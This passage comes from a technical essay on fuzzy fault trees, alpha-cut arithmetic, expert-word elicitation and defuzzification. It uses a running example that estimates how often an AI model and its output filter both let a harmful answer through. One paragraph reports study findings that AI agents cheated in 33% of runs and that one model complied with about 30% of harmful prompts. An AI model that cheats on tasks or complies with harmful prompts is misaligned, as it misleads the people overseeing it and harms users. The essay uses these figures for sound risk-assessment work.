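The usual argument for fuzzy states is that real systems degrade gradually. *Reliability Modeling and Analysis of Communication Networks* (2016) considers fuzzy logic better suited to systems that still partly work before they fail, and *A profust reliability based approach to prognostics and health management* makes a similar claim for a scale from 0 to 1. Both compare fuzzy states with the yes-or-no model. But multi-state and continuous theories also describe partial failure, so the comparison doesn't show that fuzzy sets are necessary.

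Harm in a text is a matter of degree, so the argument sounds stronger for learned components. But a multi-state model with stated weights gives the same 0.0086 and shows more clearly where the number comes from. Its weights say that a partly harmful answer is 40% as bad as a fully harmful one, which is plainly a value judgement that a colleague can challenge. Phelps points out that membership values are essentially the modeller's subjective choice, yet saying that an answer belongs to the harmful set with grade 0.4 makes that choice sound like a fact about the answer.

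The two statements can also differ in content. An answer may resemble a harmful one to grade 0.4 but do much less than 40% of the damage. In the previous section's invented uplift figures, a partly harmful answer helped an attacker only a tenth as much as a fully harmful one. Changing the weight from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the result from 0.0086 to 0.0029.

Defenders of fuzzy states can reply that grades avoid sudden jumps at boundaries. The documentation of OpenHA's *profust_reliability*, a software function based on Cai's theory, includes an example that grades a drone's height. The grade is 1 from 9.95 to 10.05, falls steadily on both sides, and reaches 0 at 9.8 and 10.2. A drone at 9.94 therefore gets almost the same grade as one at 9.96, whereas a sharp limit at 9.95 would give the first 0 and the second 1.

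For a single alert, a graded boundary is a clear improvement, as the aircraft warning system shows. With sharp states and a weight of 0.4 for state 1, an alert 67 metres before the sign scores 0 and an alert at 65 metres scores 0.4. If the grade instead rises in a straight line from 0 at 66 metres to 1 at 20 metres, the alert at 65 metres scores only 0.02.

The sloping grade does much less for the total. If each of the 1,000 invented approaches is placed in the middle of its distance band, moving the upper boundary from 66 to 50 metres lowers the average score from 0.030 to 0.018 with sharp states, and from 0.028 to 0.018 with the sloping grade. The analyst's choice of boundary therefore matters nearly as much as it does with sharp states. A continuous severity score can have the same slope, so smoothness is no reason to prefer fuzzy sets.

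Some boundaries are gradual without being vague. The 66-metre figure is based on a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react, and one who takes 2.5 seconds needs only 58 metres. The chance of stopping in time therefore changes gradually with distance. Engineers can measure that chance, so an ordinary probability describes the change better than a grade does. The same is true of an attacker's chance of success with a partly harmful answer. Grades are easier to justify when the boundary doesn't depend on a measurable fact like these, as when people disagree about whether a joke is insulting.

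Grades may also be easier to obtain. Cecile and colleagues found that physicians readily accepted them, since a temperature can be "sort of normal but also sort of high". For a chatbot, the grade could be the share of reviewers who call an answer harmful. The 0.0086 would then be the actual probability that a randomly chosen reviewer would call the result of a randomly chosen request a failure. However, it would measure how many people object rather than how much harm the answer does.

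The jumps between levels tend to return once someone has to act on the score. Zhao and colleagues finally sort their battery's reliability into five health levels, with boundaries at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, so a battery at 0.599 and one at 0.601 are in different levels.

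## Fuzzy probabilities and how a tree combines them

Membership grades can also describe a probability that isn't known exactly, for a failure that either happens or doesn't. Tanaka, Fan and colleagues (1983) brought this idea into fault trees in *Fault-Tree Analysis by Fuzzy Probability*. They gave up exact values because a system's environment changes, which makes past failures a poor guide, and because an analyst may have to allow for failures that have never happened. Both reasons apply to learned components. A detector's miss rate changes with the weather, and 3,000 tests without a harmful answer don't prove that the rate of harmful answers is zero.

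### Triangles and trapezoids

A fuzzy probability is a fuzzy number on the range 0 to 1, and its most common shape is a triangle. The triangular number (a, b, c) has grade 0 at a, rises in a straight line to 1 at b, and falls in a straight line to 0 at c:

grade of x = (x − a) / (b − a), for x from a to b

grade of x = (c − x) / (c − b), for x from b to c

All other values have grade 0. A trapezoidal number (a, b, c, d) has a flat top from b to c, which suits an analyst who finds a range of values equally credible. A plain interval is a trapezoid with vertical sides. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) reports that Tanaka and colleagues used trapezoids.

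In the running example, the model fails completely with probability 0.02 and the filter with probability 0.05. Suppose the analyst trusts these values most but can't rule out others. She describes the model's probability as (0.01, 0.02, 0.04) and the filter's as (0.02, 0.05, 0.10), perhaps based on what experts told her. A value of 0.03 for the model has grade (0.04 − 0.03) / (0.04 − 0.02) = 0.5.

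### The extension principle

A fully harmful answer reaches the user if both components fail completely, so the AND gate has to multiply two triangles. Zadeh's extension principle is a general rule for applying an ordinary function to fuzzy numbers. To grade an output value, the analyst considers every combination of inputs that produces it. Each combination gets the lowest grade among its inputs, and the output value gets the highest grade of any combination:

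grade of y = highest value, over all inputs with f(x₁, …, xₙ) = y, of the lowest grade among x₁, …, xₙ

For example, many pairs of probabilities have the product 0.002:

| Model | Filter | Grade of model's value | Grade of filter's value | Lower grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 0.080 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.0283 | 0.0707 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.032 | 0.0625 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
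| 0.040 | 0.050 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best pair is the one with equal grades, so 0.002 has grade 0.59. Dang and colleagues justify taking the lowest grade by arguing that anyone who trusts a result to some degree must trust every input at least that much.

They also apply the principle to the road trip, giving grade 1 to a phone failure probability of 0.8 and grade 0.7 to a probability of 0.5. Only the phone's probability is in doubt, so the corresponding results have the same grades: 1 for 0.368 and 0.7 for 0.23.

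### Alpha-cuts

Searching through all combinations is slow, and alpha-cuts make it unnecessary here. The alpha-cut of a fuzzy number is the interval of values whose grade is at least α. For a triangular number, it runs from a + α(b − a) to c − α(c − b). At an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the lower ends together and the upper ends together:

lower end = (0.01 + 0.01α) × (0.02 + 0.03α)

upper end = (0.04 − 0.02α) × (0.10 − 0.05α)

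| Grade α | Model | Filter | Both fail completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.0002 to 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 to 0.03 | 0.035 to 0.075 | 0.000525 to 0.00225 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

At grade 0, the interval covers everything between the triangle's outer corners. The peak is 0.001, as in the ordinary calculation. The highest value is 4 times the lowest for the model, 5 times for the filter and 20 times for the product, so the uncertainty has grown. Every AND gate multiplies its inputs' ratios in this way. If ten inputs each range from 20% below to 20% above their middle values, their product ranges from 0.11 to 6.2 times its middle value. An OR gate with ten rare failures nearly adds their probabilities, so with the same input ranges its result stays within about 20% of its middle value.

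The growth at AND gates is partly due to the rule of taking the lowest grade. Under this rule, a combination in which ten estimates are all far too low is as credible as one in which only one estimate is that far off.

### The error of the triangular shortcut

The product of two triangles is not a triangle. Its ends contain α², so its sides are curved. The upper end simplifies to 0.001 × (2 − α)², and a value x between 0.001 and 0.004 therefore has this grade:

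grade of x = 2 − √(1000x)

The usual shortcut multiplies only the three corner values and joins the results with straight lines, which here gives the triangle (0.0002, 0.001, 0.004). At grade 0.5, its interval runs from 0.0006 to 0.0025, with the lower end 14% too high and the upper end 11% too high.

Errors of this size hardly matter for one gate, since the inputs are rough. But they grow with repeated multiplication, and Giachetti and Young (1997) found in *Analysis of the error in the standard approximation used for multiplication* that they can become large enough to produce wrong results even in simple cases. For five independent filters like the one in the example, the probability that all five fail completely runs from 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ at grade 0.5. The shortcut gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.2 × 10⁻⁶, so its lower end is about three times the correct value and its upper end more than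 twice.

The shortcut overestimates the probability at an AND gate but underestimates it at an OR gate. Dang and colleagues write that such approximations generally overestimate the top event's probability, which is true only of AND gates. For an OR gate with two inputs of (0.1, 0.3, 0.5), the true interval at grade 0.5 is 0.36 to 0.64, while the shortcut gives 0.35 to 0.63. In a tree with both kinds of gate, the analyst can't assume that the shortcut gives a cautious estimate. *A Parametric Representation of Fuzzy Numbers and Their Arithmetic Operators* (Giachetti, 1997) proposes describing each fuzzy number by six parameters, so that products keep the same form. Alpha-cuts are simpler because they don't require the result to have any particular shape.

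### When an event appears twice

Calculating a tree gate by gate with intervals is correct only if each basic event appears in the calculation once. *Uncertainty handling in quantitative BDD-based fault-tree analysis by interval computation* (Jacob, Dubois and Cardoso, 2011) gives an example with two events, A with probability a between 0.3 and 0.8, and B with probability b between 0.4 and 0.6. The OR formula, 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b), gives a range of 0.58 to 0.92. A decision diagram calculates the same probability as a + (1 − a) × b. The two formulas always agree for ordinary numbers, but interval arithmetic on the second gives 0.38 to 1.22 because a appears in it twice.

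The impossible probability of 1.22 arises because the calculation uses 0.8 for a in one place and 0.3 in the other. In practice, this kind of inconsistency can widen a range considerably. *An Imprecise Fault Tree Approach to Quantifying Reliability Bounds*, by Belkacem, Lounis and colleagues, includes a case study of corrosion in a boiler's water supply, where a method that keeps track of repeated quantities narrowed the range for the system's unavailability by 22.7%.

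Fuzzy arithmetic inside a decision diagram fails for the same reason. Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024) prove this in *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized*, using an example with the same structure function as the Utrecht fish lock. In terms of the lock, the public and the operator each fail with probability 0.5. The electricity is either certain to work or certain to fail, and both possibilities have grade 1. The lock therefore fails with probability 0.25 or 1. The diagram also produces 0.5 and 0.75, which would require the electricity to work on one branch and fail on the other. The three researchers left the general case of shared events as an open problem.

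Engineers were already using a method that avoids the error, but it lacked a general proof. Suresh, Babar and Venkat Raj (1996), in *Uncertainty in fault tree analysis*, note that the early fuzzy methods could not handle repeated events, and credit Soman and Misra with a simple alpha-cut method in 1993.

### The theorem of 2025

Dang and colleagues supplied one in 2025, in the paper that also contains the road trip. Let U be the ordinary calculation, which turns exact probabilities of basic events into the exact probability of the top event. The theorem gives the alpha-cut of the top event's fuzzy probability:

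lower end = U(lower ends of all the inputs' alpha-cuts)

upper end = U(upper ends of all the inputs' alpha-cuts)

The proof depends on the tree being monotone, which means that an additional failure never prevents the top event. Suppose each basic event is assigned a random number between 0 and 1 and occurs if that number is no higher than its probability. For the same draws, raising a probability can only add failures, so U is lowest when all inputs are at their lower ends and highest when all are at their upper ends. U is also continuous, so it takes every value in between.

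Each run of U uses ordinary numbers, so the electricity has the same probability wherever it appears in the tree. Shared events therefore cause no errors, and any exact algorithm for ordinary trees works, including a decision diagram. With N alpha-cuts, the analyst runs the algorithm 2N times. The inputs' alpha-cuts must be intervals, as those of triangles and trapezoids are. An electricity supply whose failure probability can only be 0 or 1, with nothing in between, does not meet this requirement.

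Dang and colleagues' method took less than 3 seconds on each of 125 randomly generated fault trees. The trees had an average of 239 nodes, and many of their events could feed several gates. The team gave each basic event a triangle from 20% below to 20% above its original probability, used 10 alpha-cuts, and ran the ordinary calculations in an existing program called Storm. In a separate test on trees without shared events, a gate-by-gate calculation took about a second for the largest tree, which had around 1,000 nodes.

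These tests measured speed and did not check the quality of the fuzzy inputs. The method runs the ordinary algorithm 20 times, so it cannot solve a tree that is too large for that algorithm. With 10 cuts, the grades run from 0.1 to 1, which leaves out the full range at grade 0. In the running example, the widest interval would be 0.00025 to 0.0036 instead of 0.0002 to 0.004. An analyst who cares about the worst case should add a cut at 0.

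Without monotonicity, the two runs can miss most of the range. Jacob and colleagues consider the event that A and B both occur or both fail to occur, with the same input ranges as before. The probability is 0.54 with both inputs at their lower ends and 0.56 with both at their upper ends, but it falls to 0.44 when a is 0.8 and b is 0.4. The true range is 0.44 to 0.56. They solve this by trying both ends of every input that appears in the tree both with and without a NOT. The amount of computation grows quickly, since ten such inputs require 1,024 combinations.

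### Fuzzy numbers for several states

For a component with more than two states, the calculation must also keep the state probabilities adding up to 1. The probabilities of a filter's three states, for example, can't all be at the upper ends of their ranges at once. Misra and Soman (1995) extended the alpha-cut method to such components in *Multi State Fault Tree Analysis Using Fuzzy Probability Vectors and Resolution Identity*, and knew of no earlier attempt to do so.

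Using one tree per level is a simple way to stay within the 2025 theorem's logic. The analyst gives fuzzy numbers to the events "the filter is in state 0" and "the filter is in state 1 or worse", instead of to each state separately. The random-number argument still works, with one number per component setting its state. Raising either probability never lowers the system's probability of falling short, so two runs per alpha-cut are enough for each level. The probability of exactly state 1 is harder to bound because it is the difference between two results that depend on the same inputs.

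### What the calculation adds to its inputs

Since each alpha-cut is an interval, the method is interval arithmetic repeated at several grades. The result at each grade depends only on the inputs' intervals at that grade. The tree adds its structure and the assumption of independence, but no information about how often anything fails.

The curve between the corners can therefore look more informative than it is. The analyst in the running example chose only three values for each component, and the triangular shape determined the grades in between. If nobody asked the experts which values should have a grade of 0.5, the interval from 0.000525 to 0.00225 reflects the convention of drawing straight sides. An analyst who knows only the outer limits could report only the range from 0.0002 to 0.004.

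Someone also has to choose which grade counts before using the curve to make a decision, and neither the fault tree nor the theorem provides a way to choose it. Suppose the company has promised to withdraw the model if the probability of a fully harmful answer exceeds 0.002. The interval's upper end is 0.00225 at grade 0.5, which is above the limit, and 0.00196 at grade 0.6, which is just below it.

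More usefully, a fuzzy fault tree can show which inputs are most worth studying. Suresh and colleagues calculate the top event's probability once with all inputs fuzzy, then again with one input fixed at its middle value, and measure how far the alpha-cuts move. They tried this on a tree with nine basic events for a reactor's protection system. An event that could cause failure alone contributed most to the probability of failure, but two others contributed more to the uncertainty. Better data on those two would narrow the result most.

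In the running example, fixing the model's probability at 0.02 shrinks the full range to between 0.0004 and 0.002, and fixing the filter's at 0.05 shrinks it to between 0.0005 and 0.002. Either step narrows the range by more than half, so the company could start with whichever component is cheaper to test.

### Errors that fuzzy inputs do not cover

If the model and the filter both tend to fail on oddly phrased requests, the true probability that both fail completely is 0.0048. This is outside the fuzzy result's full range of 0.0002 to 0.004, so it has grade 0. The analyst gave grade 1 to the correct averages, 0.02 and 0.05, so the error comes only from assuming that the two failures are independent.

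More data on each component would make this worse. As separate tests of the model and the filter accumulate, the triangles narrow towards 0.02 and 0.05 and the result narrows towards 0.001, so the analyst becomes more confident in a figure that is almost five times too low.

Widening the inputs is a poor remedy. If the model's triangle stays the same, the filter's triangle would have to extend to 0.12 for the result to include 0.0048, even though tests may show clearly that the filter fails completely on 5% of requests. The wider triangle would also mislead anyone who reused it in a tree where the filter works alone.

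*A new method for fuzzy fault tree analysis* (Misra and Weber, 1989) distinguishes imprecise failure data from uncertainty about how failures depend on each other, and proposes a fuzzy method for handling both. The 2025 theorem handles only the imprecise data, because its definition of U assumes independent basic events. In *Fuzzy Probability for System Reliability*, Dunyak and Wunsch object that fuzzy fault trees are incomplete because independent operations can't describe many events of practical interest. Their theory assigns a fuzzy probability to every set of outcomes, but it also starts from independent inputs, so it would not help with a shared weakness that the analyst has overlooked.

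An analyst can also drop the independence assumption altogether. *Evaluating the Uncertainty of a Boolean Formula with Belief Functions* treats independence and exact probabilities as separate assumptions, and warns that giving up such assumptions can make results less precise. Here the result becomes much less precise. Even if the average failure probabilities are exactly 0.02 and 0.05, the two components might never fail on the same request, or the filter might fail every time the model does, so the probability that both fail could be anything from 0 to 0.02. This range includes 0.0048, but its upper end is 20 times the original estimate.

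Adding the context to the tree gives a narrower answer. In the earlier example, the probability that both components fail was 0.0003 + 0.09 × w, where w is the share of oddly phrased requests. If the analyst knows this share only as the triangular number (0.02, 0.05, 0.10), the result runs from 0.0021 to 0.0093, with its peak at 0.0048. Fuzzy numbers represent uncertainty about the share well, but only after someone has noticed that phrasing matters and given it a branch.

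## From experts' words to a failure probability

The triangles in the previous section need numbers for their corners. When a component has no failure records, analysts often ask experts for words such as "low" or "fairly high" instead of probabilities. They turn each word into a fuzzy number, combine the numbers, reduce the result to a score from 0 to 1 called the failure possibility, and convert that score to a probability. Yazdi and Kabir, in *A Fuzzy Bayesian Network approach for Risk Analysis in Process Industries*, apply these steps to a line that carries ethylene through a chemical plant.

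We can apply the same steps to the output filter in the running example. Suppose three experts judge how likely the filter is to fail completely, and answer "low", "low" and "medium". They don't know the true probability, which is 0.05.

### Choosing and weighting the experts

In *A review of applications of fuzzy sets to safety and reliability engineering*, Kabir and Papadopoulos reproduce a common scoring table that gives an expert up to five points each for job title, years of experience and education. A chief engineer with a doctorate and 20 years of experience gets 15 points, while an operator with the same experience and a secondary-school education gets 7. An expert's weight is their share of the total points given to all the experts. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Using the Fuzzy Fault Tree Analysis* (Bekbaki, Nebhani and colleagues, 2017) added age as a fourth criterion, with more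 points for older experts.

Such tables measure seniority, which is only loosely related to knowing how often something fails. The person who knows most about an AI filter may have spent the past six months trying to get around it, yet score badly on all four criteria.

Yazdi and Kabir consider the points too subjective. They compare the experts in pairs and calculate the weights from the comparisons, using the fuzzy analytic hierarchy process. This makes the weights more systematic, but somebody still has to judge how much better one expert is than another. Testing the experts on questions with known answers would be more informative.

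### Combining the words

Experts often choose from seven words, ranging from "very low" to "very high". Yazdi and Kabir justify the number by the old finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Each word stands for a triangle or trapezoid on a scale from 0 to 1. Kabir and Papadopoulos warn that results may vary from user to user, because whoever sets up the scale decides where the shapes go.

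In this example, "low" is (0.1, 0.25, 0.4) and "medium" is (0.3, 0.5, 0.7). These are positions on the scale, not probabilities, so "medium" does not mean that the filter fails half the time. With equal weights, the analyst averages each corner:

(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3)/3 = 0.167, (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5)/3 = 0.333, (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.7)/3 = 0.5

The combined opinion is the triangle (0.167, 0.333, 0.5).

Similarity aggregation gives more weight to experts whose answers resemble the others'. If similarity is 1 minus the average distance between corners, "low" and "medium" have a similarity of 0.75. The two experts who agree then get weights of 0.35 each and the third gets 0.30, so the peak moves only from 0.333 to 0.325. The method limits the influence of a careless answer, but also that of an expert who is the only one to have seen a new attack. Yazdi and Kabir cite earlier work that found no way to show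 that one method of combining opinions is better than another.

Averaging also hides disagreement. Suppose the scale also includes "high", with the triangle (0.6, 0.75, 0.9), and the three experts answer "low", "medium" and "high". Their average is (0.333, 0.5, 0.667). If all three had said "medium", the average would have been (0.3, 0.5, 0.7), which has the same peak but is slightly wider, so the experts appear slightly more certain when they all give different answers than when they agree.

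### Onisawa's formula

Defuzzification reduces the combined triangle to one number. The simplest method takes the centre of its area, which for a triangle is the average of the three corners. Here that gives a score of s = 0.333. Most studies then use a formula due to the Japanese researcher Takehisa Onisawa:

probability = 10^(−K), with K = 2.301 × ((1 − s)/s)^(1/3)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0. For s = 0.333, (1 − s)/s is 2, its cube root is 1.26 and K is 2.90, so the probability is about 0.0013. If the third expert also says "low", that one change lowers the score to 0.25 and reduces the probability by a factor of 2.6, to 0.0005.

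The experts' weights matter less in this case. Suppose two experts have 15 points each and the third has 7. The probability is 0.0009 if the expert with 7 points is the one who says "medium", and 0.0015 if it is one of the others. The order of the steps also matters, since converting each expert's word to a probability before averaging gives 0.0020 instead of 0.0013.

The formula comes from research on human error. Onisawa (1986), in *Performance Shaping Factors modelling using human error possibility and Fuzzy integrals*, defined an "error possibility" based on a person's error rate and its lower and upper bounds, and tested a model of influences such as fatigue in four kinds of computer experiment. Onisawa (1988), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Fuzzy Reliability Analysis*, used a "failure possibility" for machines alongside the error possibility for people. In both cases, Onisawa started from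 a failure or error rate and adjusted it for conditions such as stress. Fuzzy fault trees instead convert a possibility into an estimate of a rate that nobody has measured.

Purba, Lu and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Approach for Fault Tree Analysis*, credit the underlying function to another of Onisawa's articles from 1988, on human reliability. They describe the constant as a safety criterion based on the lowest bound of the error rate and on error rates in routine work. The value 2.301 is the logarithm of 200, so a score of exactly 0.5 becomes one failure in 200. That may be a sensible midpoint for people doing routine tasks, but it has no evident connection with valves or language models. (Purba and colleagues print the function in both directions, and the two versions disagree. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.17 in one and 0.005 in the other. Their worked examples use the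 second, which is also the version in the other studies.)

According to Kabir and Papadopoulos, a failure possibility may set an upper limit on the failure probability, because whatever is probable must also be possible. If so, a score of 0.333 means only that the probability is between 0 and 0.333. The specific value of 0.0013 within that range comes from the formula's constant and cube root rather than from anything the experts said.

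### The same words with four defuzzification methods

The three studies that spell out their calculations each use a different way of getting from the fuzzy number to the score, and none uses the centre of area alone. Applied to the same triangle, (0.167, 0.333, 0.5), and followed by the same formula, the methods give these results:

| Method | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of area | 0.333 | 0.0013 |
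| Left and right scores (Yazdi and Kabir) | 0.357 | 0.0016 |
| Distance from zero to the centre of the shape (Purba and colleagues) | 0.471 | 0.0041 |
| (4a + b + c)/18 (Bekbaki and colleagues) | 0.083 | 0.0000076 |

The highest probability is more than 500 times the lowest, although the experts, their words and the conversion formula are all the same. The choice of method affects the probability far more here than whether the third expert says "low" or "medium".

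Yazdi and Kabir's method finds where the sides of the fuzzy number cross two diagonal lines. (The manuscript's formula for the right-hand score has 1 − d in place of d, the number's upper corner. The table uses the version that follows from their definition.)

In the method of Purba and colleagues, the score depends on the height of the shape's centre as well as its horizontal position. A triangle's centre is always a third of the way up, so its score can't fall below 0.333 and its probability can't fall below 0.0013, however unlikely the experts think the failure is. A trapezoid for "very high" with corners at 0.8, 0.95, 1 and 1 scores 1.01, which the formula converts to an impossible probability of 3.4.

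The method used to convert fuzzy numbers into single probabilities affects which parts of a system look most dangerous. Purba and colleagues apply their method to a reactor's emergency cooling system, in which some events have an assumed failure rate of 0.00015 and the rest have fuzzy numbers. Their method converts the fuzzy numbers to 0.0046 and 0.0023, and the six events ranked most important all have fuzzy estimates. Purba and colleagues conclude that engineers should redesign or change those parts. The centre of area would have converted the same fuzzy numbers to 0.0002 and 0.0003, much closer to the 0.00015 assumed for the other events.

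### A "very high" probability of one in nine

Even with the centre of area, the formula has a scale of its own. Applied to the seven words as Kabir and Papadopoulos define them, it gives:

| Word | Score | Probability | One failure in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.07 | 0.0000036 | 280,000 |
| Low | 0.20 | 0.00022 | 4,500 |
| Fairly low | 0.35 | 0.0015 | 670 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.005 | 200 |
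| Fairly high | 0.65 | 0.013 | 74 |
| High | 0.80 | 0.036 | 28 |
| Very high | 0.93 | 0.107 | 9 |

Moving from "very low" to "low" multiplies the probability by about 63, while moving from "high" to "very high" only triples it. This is reasonable for industrial parts, because their failure rates range over several powers of ten, and a pump that failed once in 28 demands would be very unreliable.

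A filter that misses one harmful answer in twenty needs a score of about 0.85 for the formula to give the right failure probability. To produce that score, two of the three experts would have to call the filter's failure probability "high" and the third "very high". But an expert who knows that the filter stops 95% of harmful answers could easily call its chance of failure "low", especially if other filters are worse. People judge a word like "low" by comparison with similar things, while the formula's midpoint is fixed at one failure in 200. The answers "low", "low" and "medium" in the running example give a probability of 0.0013, about 40 times below the true one.

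An AND gate multiplies such errors. If the experts give the same three answers for the model, whose true probability of complete failure is 0.02, the calculated probability that both fail is 0.0000016. If the failures are independent, the true probability is 0.001, more than 600 times higher.

Some AI failure rates are higher than any probability the seven words can produce. One of the models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested complied with about 30% of harmful prompts, and the AI agents in Kouremetis's study cheated in 33% of runs under ordinary instructions. Three answers of "very high" give a failure probability of only 0.107. A probability of 0.30 requires a score of 0.988, and none of the words has a score above 0.93. The top twentieth of the scale covers every probability from 0.14 to 1, which is where many AI error rates lie.

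The formula overstates the probability of very rare failures only if experts avoid the bottom of the scale. If an expert rates an event that happens once in a million demands as "low", the resulting probability is too high by a factor of about 220. A tree that mixes AI components with conventional hardware could therefore understate the risk from the AI and overstate the risk from the hardware, leading engineers to focus on the wrong part of the system.

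### A probability per request or per year

The formula also contains no unit of time. For events with known failure rates, Yazdi and Kabir calculate the probability as 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the number of failures per year and t is the time between inspections. Doubling t roughly doubles the probability of a rare failure. Events that experts described in words keep the same probability whatever t is, unless someone asks the experts again. Combining both kinds of event in one tree makes sense only if the experts had the same interval in mind.

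For an AI system, the possible units differ more in size. A filter that misses 5% of harmful answers has a low chance of missing the next one, but over 100 independent harmful answers it has a 99.4% chance of missing at least one. An expert could honestly say "low" about a single answer and "very high" about a week of use. The question therefore has to specify the unit and the operating context, including whether the requests come from ordinary users or from attackers.

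### Agreement between two scales

Bekbaki and colleagues tested how much the choice of rating scale affects the computed probability. Their fault tree had 32 basic events, and its top event was the shutdown of a furnace in a refinery's sulphur recovery unit. Four experts, including a senior engineer and an operations technician, rated every basic event on both a five-word scale and a six-word scale. The top event's probability was 3.64 × 10⁻⁴ per year with five words and 4.76 × 10⁻⁴ with six. Bekbaki and colleagues say this confirms that the approach is consistent.

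The extra word made a difference of only 31%, which is reassuringly small for this kind of estimate. But both calculations used the same experts, weights, defuzzification method and conversion formula, so an error in any of these would affect both results similarly.

The choice of defuzzification formula shows how large an error shared by both scales could be. With the formula that Bekbaki and colleagues used, "high" becomes a probability of 0.0003 on the five-word scale and 0.0004 on the six-word scale. With the centre of area, it would become 0.025 and 0.036. Both values would be about 100 times higher but would agree about as well as before, so the agreement can't show which pair is right, or whether either is. With Bekbaki and colleagues' formula, "very high" never means more than about 0.0008, so no answer on either scale could describe the filter in the running example.

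Checking whether the estimates are accurate requires comparing them with recorded failures. *A fuzzy reliability assessment of basic events of fault trees* (Purba, Lu and colleagues, 2014) does this with operating data from nuclear power plants. This is the right kind of test, but it can only cover components that have records. Experts may know roughly how often those components fail, so their success would not show that they can judge a new component, or that the same words work for AI.

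*Fuzzy Human Reliability Analysis* (Baziuk, Rivera and Núñez Mc Leod, 2016) describes three ways to correct for experts' biases: comparing their judgments with actual events, assuming that a person's bias is stable across similar questions, and asking how confident the person is. Asking about confidence does not help if the scale is wrong, since an expert can be quite sure that "low" is the right word for a 5% failure rate. A stable bias is easier to correct, but measuring it requires some questions with known answers.

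Another problem is that the procedure treats "high" the same whether an expert says it as a precaution or as a best guess. Baziuk and colleagues cite the human-reliability researcher Erik Hollnagel's complaint that analysts often deliberately set error probabilities high to make up for the weaknesses of their methods.

### Repairing the conversion

In *On Converting Crisp Failure Possibility into Probability for Reliability of Complex Systems* (2021), Sahin and colleagues point out drawbacks in one of the conversion formulas. They propose improving the formula rather than abandoning the conversion, and suggest that researchers rethink earlier studies. This suggestion is fair because changing the formula would change every probability derived from experts' words, and could change which parts of a system rank as most critical.

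One simple change is to choose a constant that suits the component. If a typical AI filter fails completely on 5% of harmful answers, a score of 0.5 should mean a failure probability of 0.05, and the constant becomes the logarithm of 20, or 1.301. The answers "low", "low" and "medium" then give 0.023 instead of 0.0013, which is much closer to the true value for this filter but still less than half of it. Three answers of "very high" would give 0.28.

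Setting the new constant requires knowing how often typical filters fail. An analyst who knows this could share it with the experts directly and define "low" as, say, one miss in 100 and "medium" as one in 20. Each word would then already have a probability, so the conversion formula would be unnecessary. Experts could also see at once if a word did not mean what they intended.

### Uncertainty lost before the tree

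In some studies, Dang and colleagues report, every basic event is defuzzified before the tree is calculated, so the top event's probability is an ordinary, "crisp" number. The analyst can then mix measured and estimated probabilities, use standard software, or move the tree into a Bayesian network, as Yazdi and Kabir do to represent dependence between events. But the final result no longer shows that nobody knew the probabilities exactly.

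The triangle for the filter ran from 0.167 to 0.5. Onisawa's formula converts those ends to 0.00012 and 0.005, so the highest probability in the experts' combined answer is 43 times the lowest. Defuzzification replaces this range with 0.0013. If the model has the same triangle, the probability that both components fail runs from about 0.00000001 to 0.000025, but the defuzzified calculation gives only the single value 0.0000016.

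Keeping the range takes little extra work. A higher score always gives a higher probability, so the analyst can convert both ends of each alpha-cut and pass them through the tree with the method that Dang and colleagues proved correct in 2025. Readers would then see that the result could be off by a factor of more than ten in either direction.

That would not be enough in this example, however, because the true probability of 0.001 is 40 times the top of the range. The range shows how vague the experts' words are on the formula's scale, but not whether that scale suits an AI filter.

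## What a fuzzy probability means and what could replace it

An estimate can be wrong only if its numbers mean something definite. The triangle for the model's probability of complete failure, (0.01, 0.02, 0.04), gives the value 0.03 a grade of 0.5. Suppose one analyst accepts that grade and another thinks it should be 0.7. They run 10,000 tests and find that the true value is very close to 0.03. This doesn't settle their dispute, and neither would a result of 0.02, because both analysts allowed for these values without ruling out others. A result of 0.05, which is outside the triangle, would count equally against both.

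### Cooke's demand for a definition

In *The anatomy of the squizzel*, Cooke (2004) recalls asking Didier Dubois, a leading possibility theorist, how many legs a squizzel has. Dubois asked what a squizzel was. Cooke has the same question when people ask for a degree of possibility or a membership grade. These terms lack an operational definition, a rule that connects the number to something people can observe or do, stated without the word "fuzzy".

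Probability has such a rule, from the statistician Leonard Savage. John can choose between two lottery tickets. One pays $10,000 if France wins the next World Cup and $100 otherwise, and the other pays the same amounts if the United States wins. If John chooses the French ticket, he believes in a French victory at least as strongly as in an American one. Savage proved that if a person's choices follow a few consistency rules, exactly one set of probabilities describes their beliefs.

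Cooke also objects to the minimum rule, using the example of an email from a stranger called Quincy, who is as likely to be a man as a woman. If "Quincy is a man" and "Quincy is a woman" each have a grade of 1/2, the minimum rule also gives a grade of 1/2 to "Quincy is both a man and a woman". No rule that uses only the two grades can take into account that the two statements exclude each other.

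This objection is weaker than it looks. *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (Walley, 1996) points out that in possibility theory, the minimum is only an upper limit for "A and B" when A and B interact. An analyst can therefore treat "man" and "woman" as each fully possible and "man and woman" as impossible. A fuzzy fault tree applies the minimum to the failure probabilities of the model and the filter, which are separate unknowns that don't exclude each other.

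The demand for a definition is harder to answer. Dubois and colleagues proposed one based on choices, which Cooke calls a significant attempt. Under this definition, roughly, people compare actions only by their best or worst consequences. Someone who prefers $100 to a coin toss that wins or loses a million dollars, and prefers $100 to $99, must then also prefer $100 to a coin toss that pays either a million dollars or $99, though few people would turn down that second toss.

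### The case for ordinary probability and the replies

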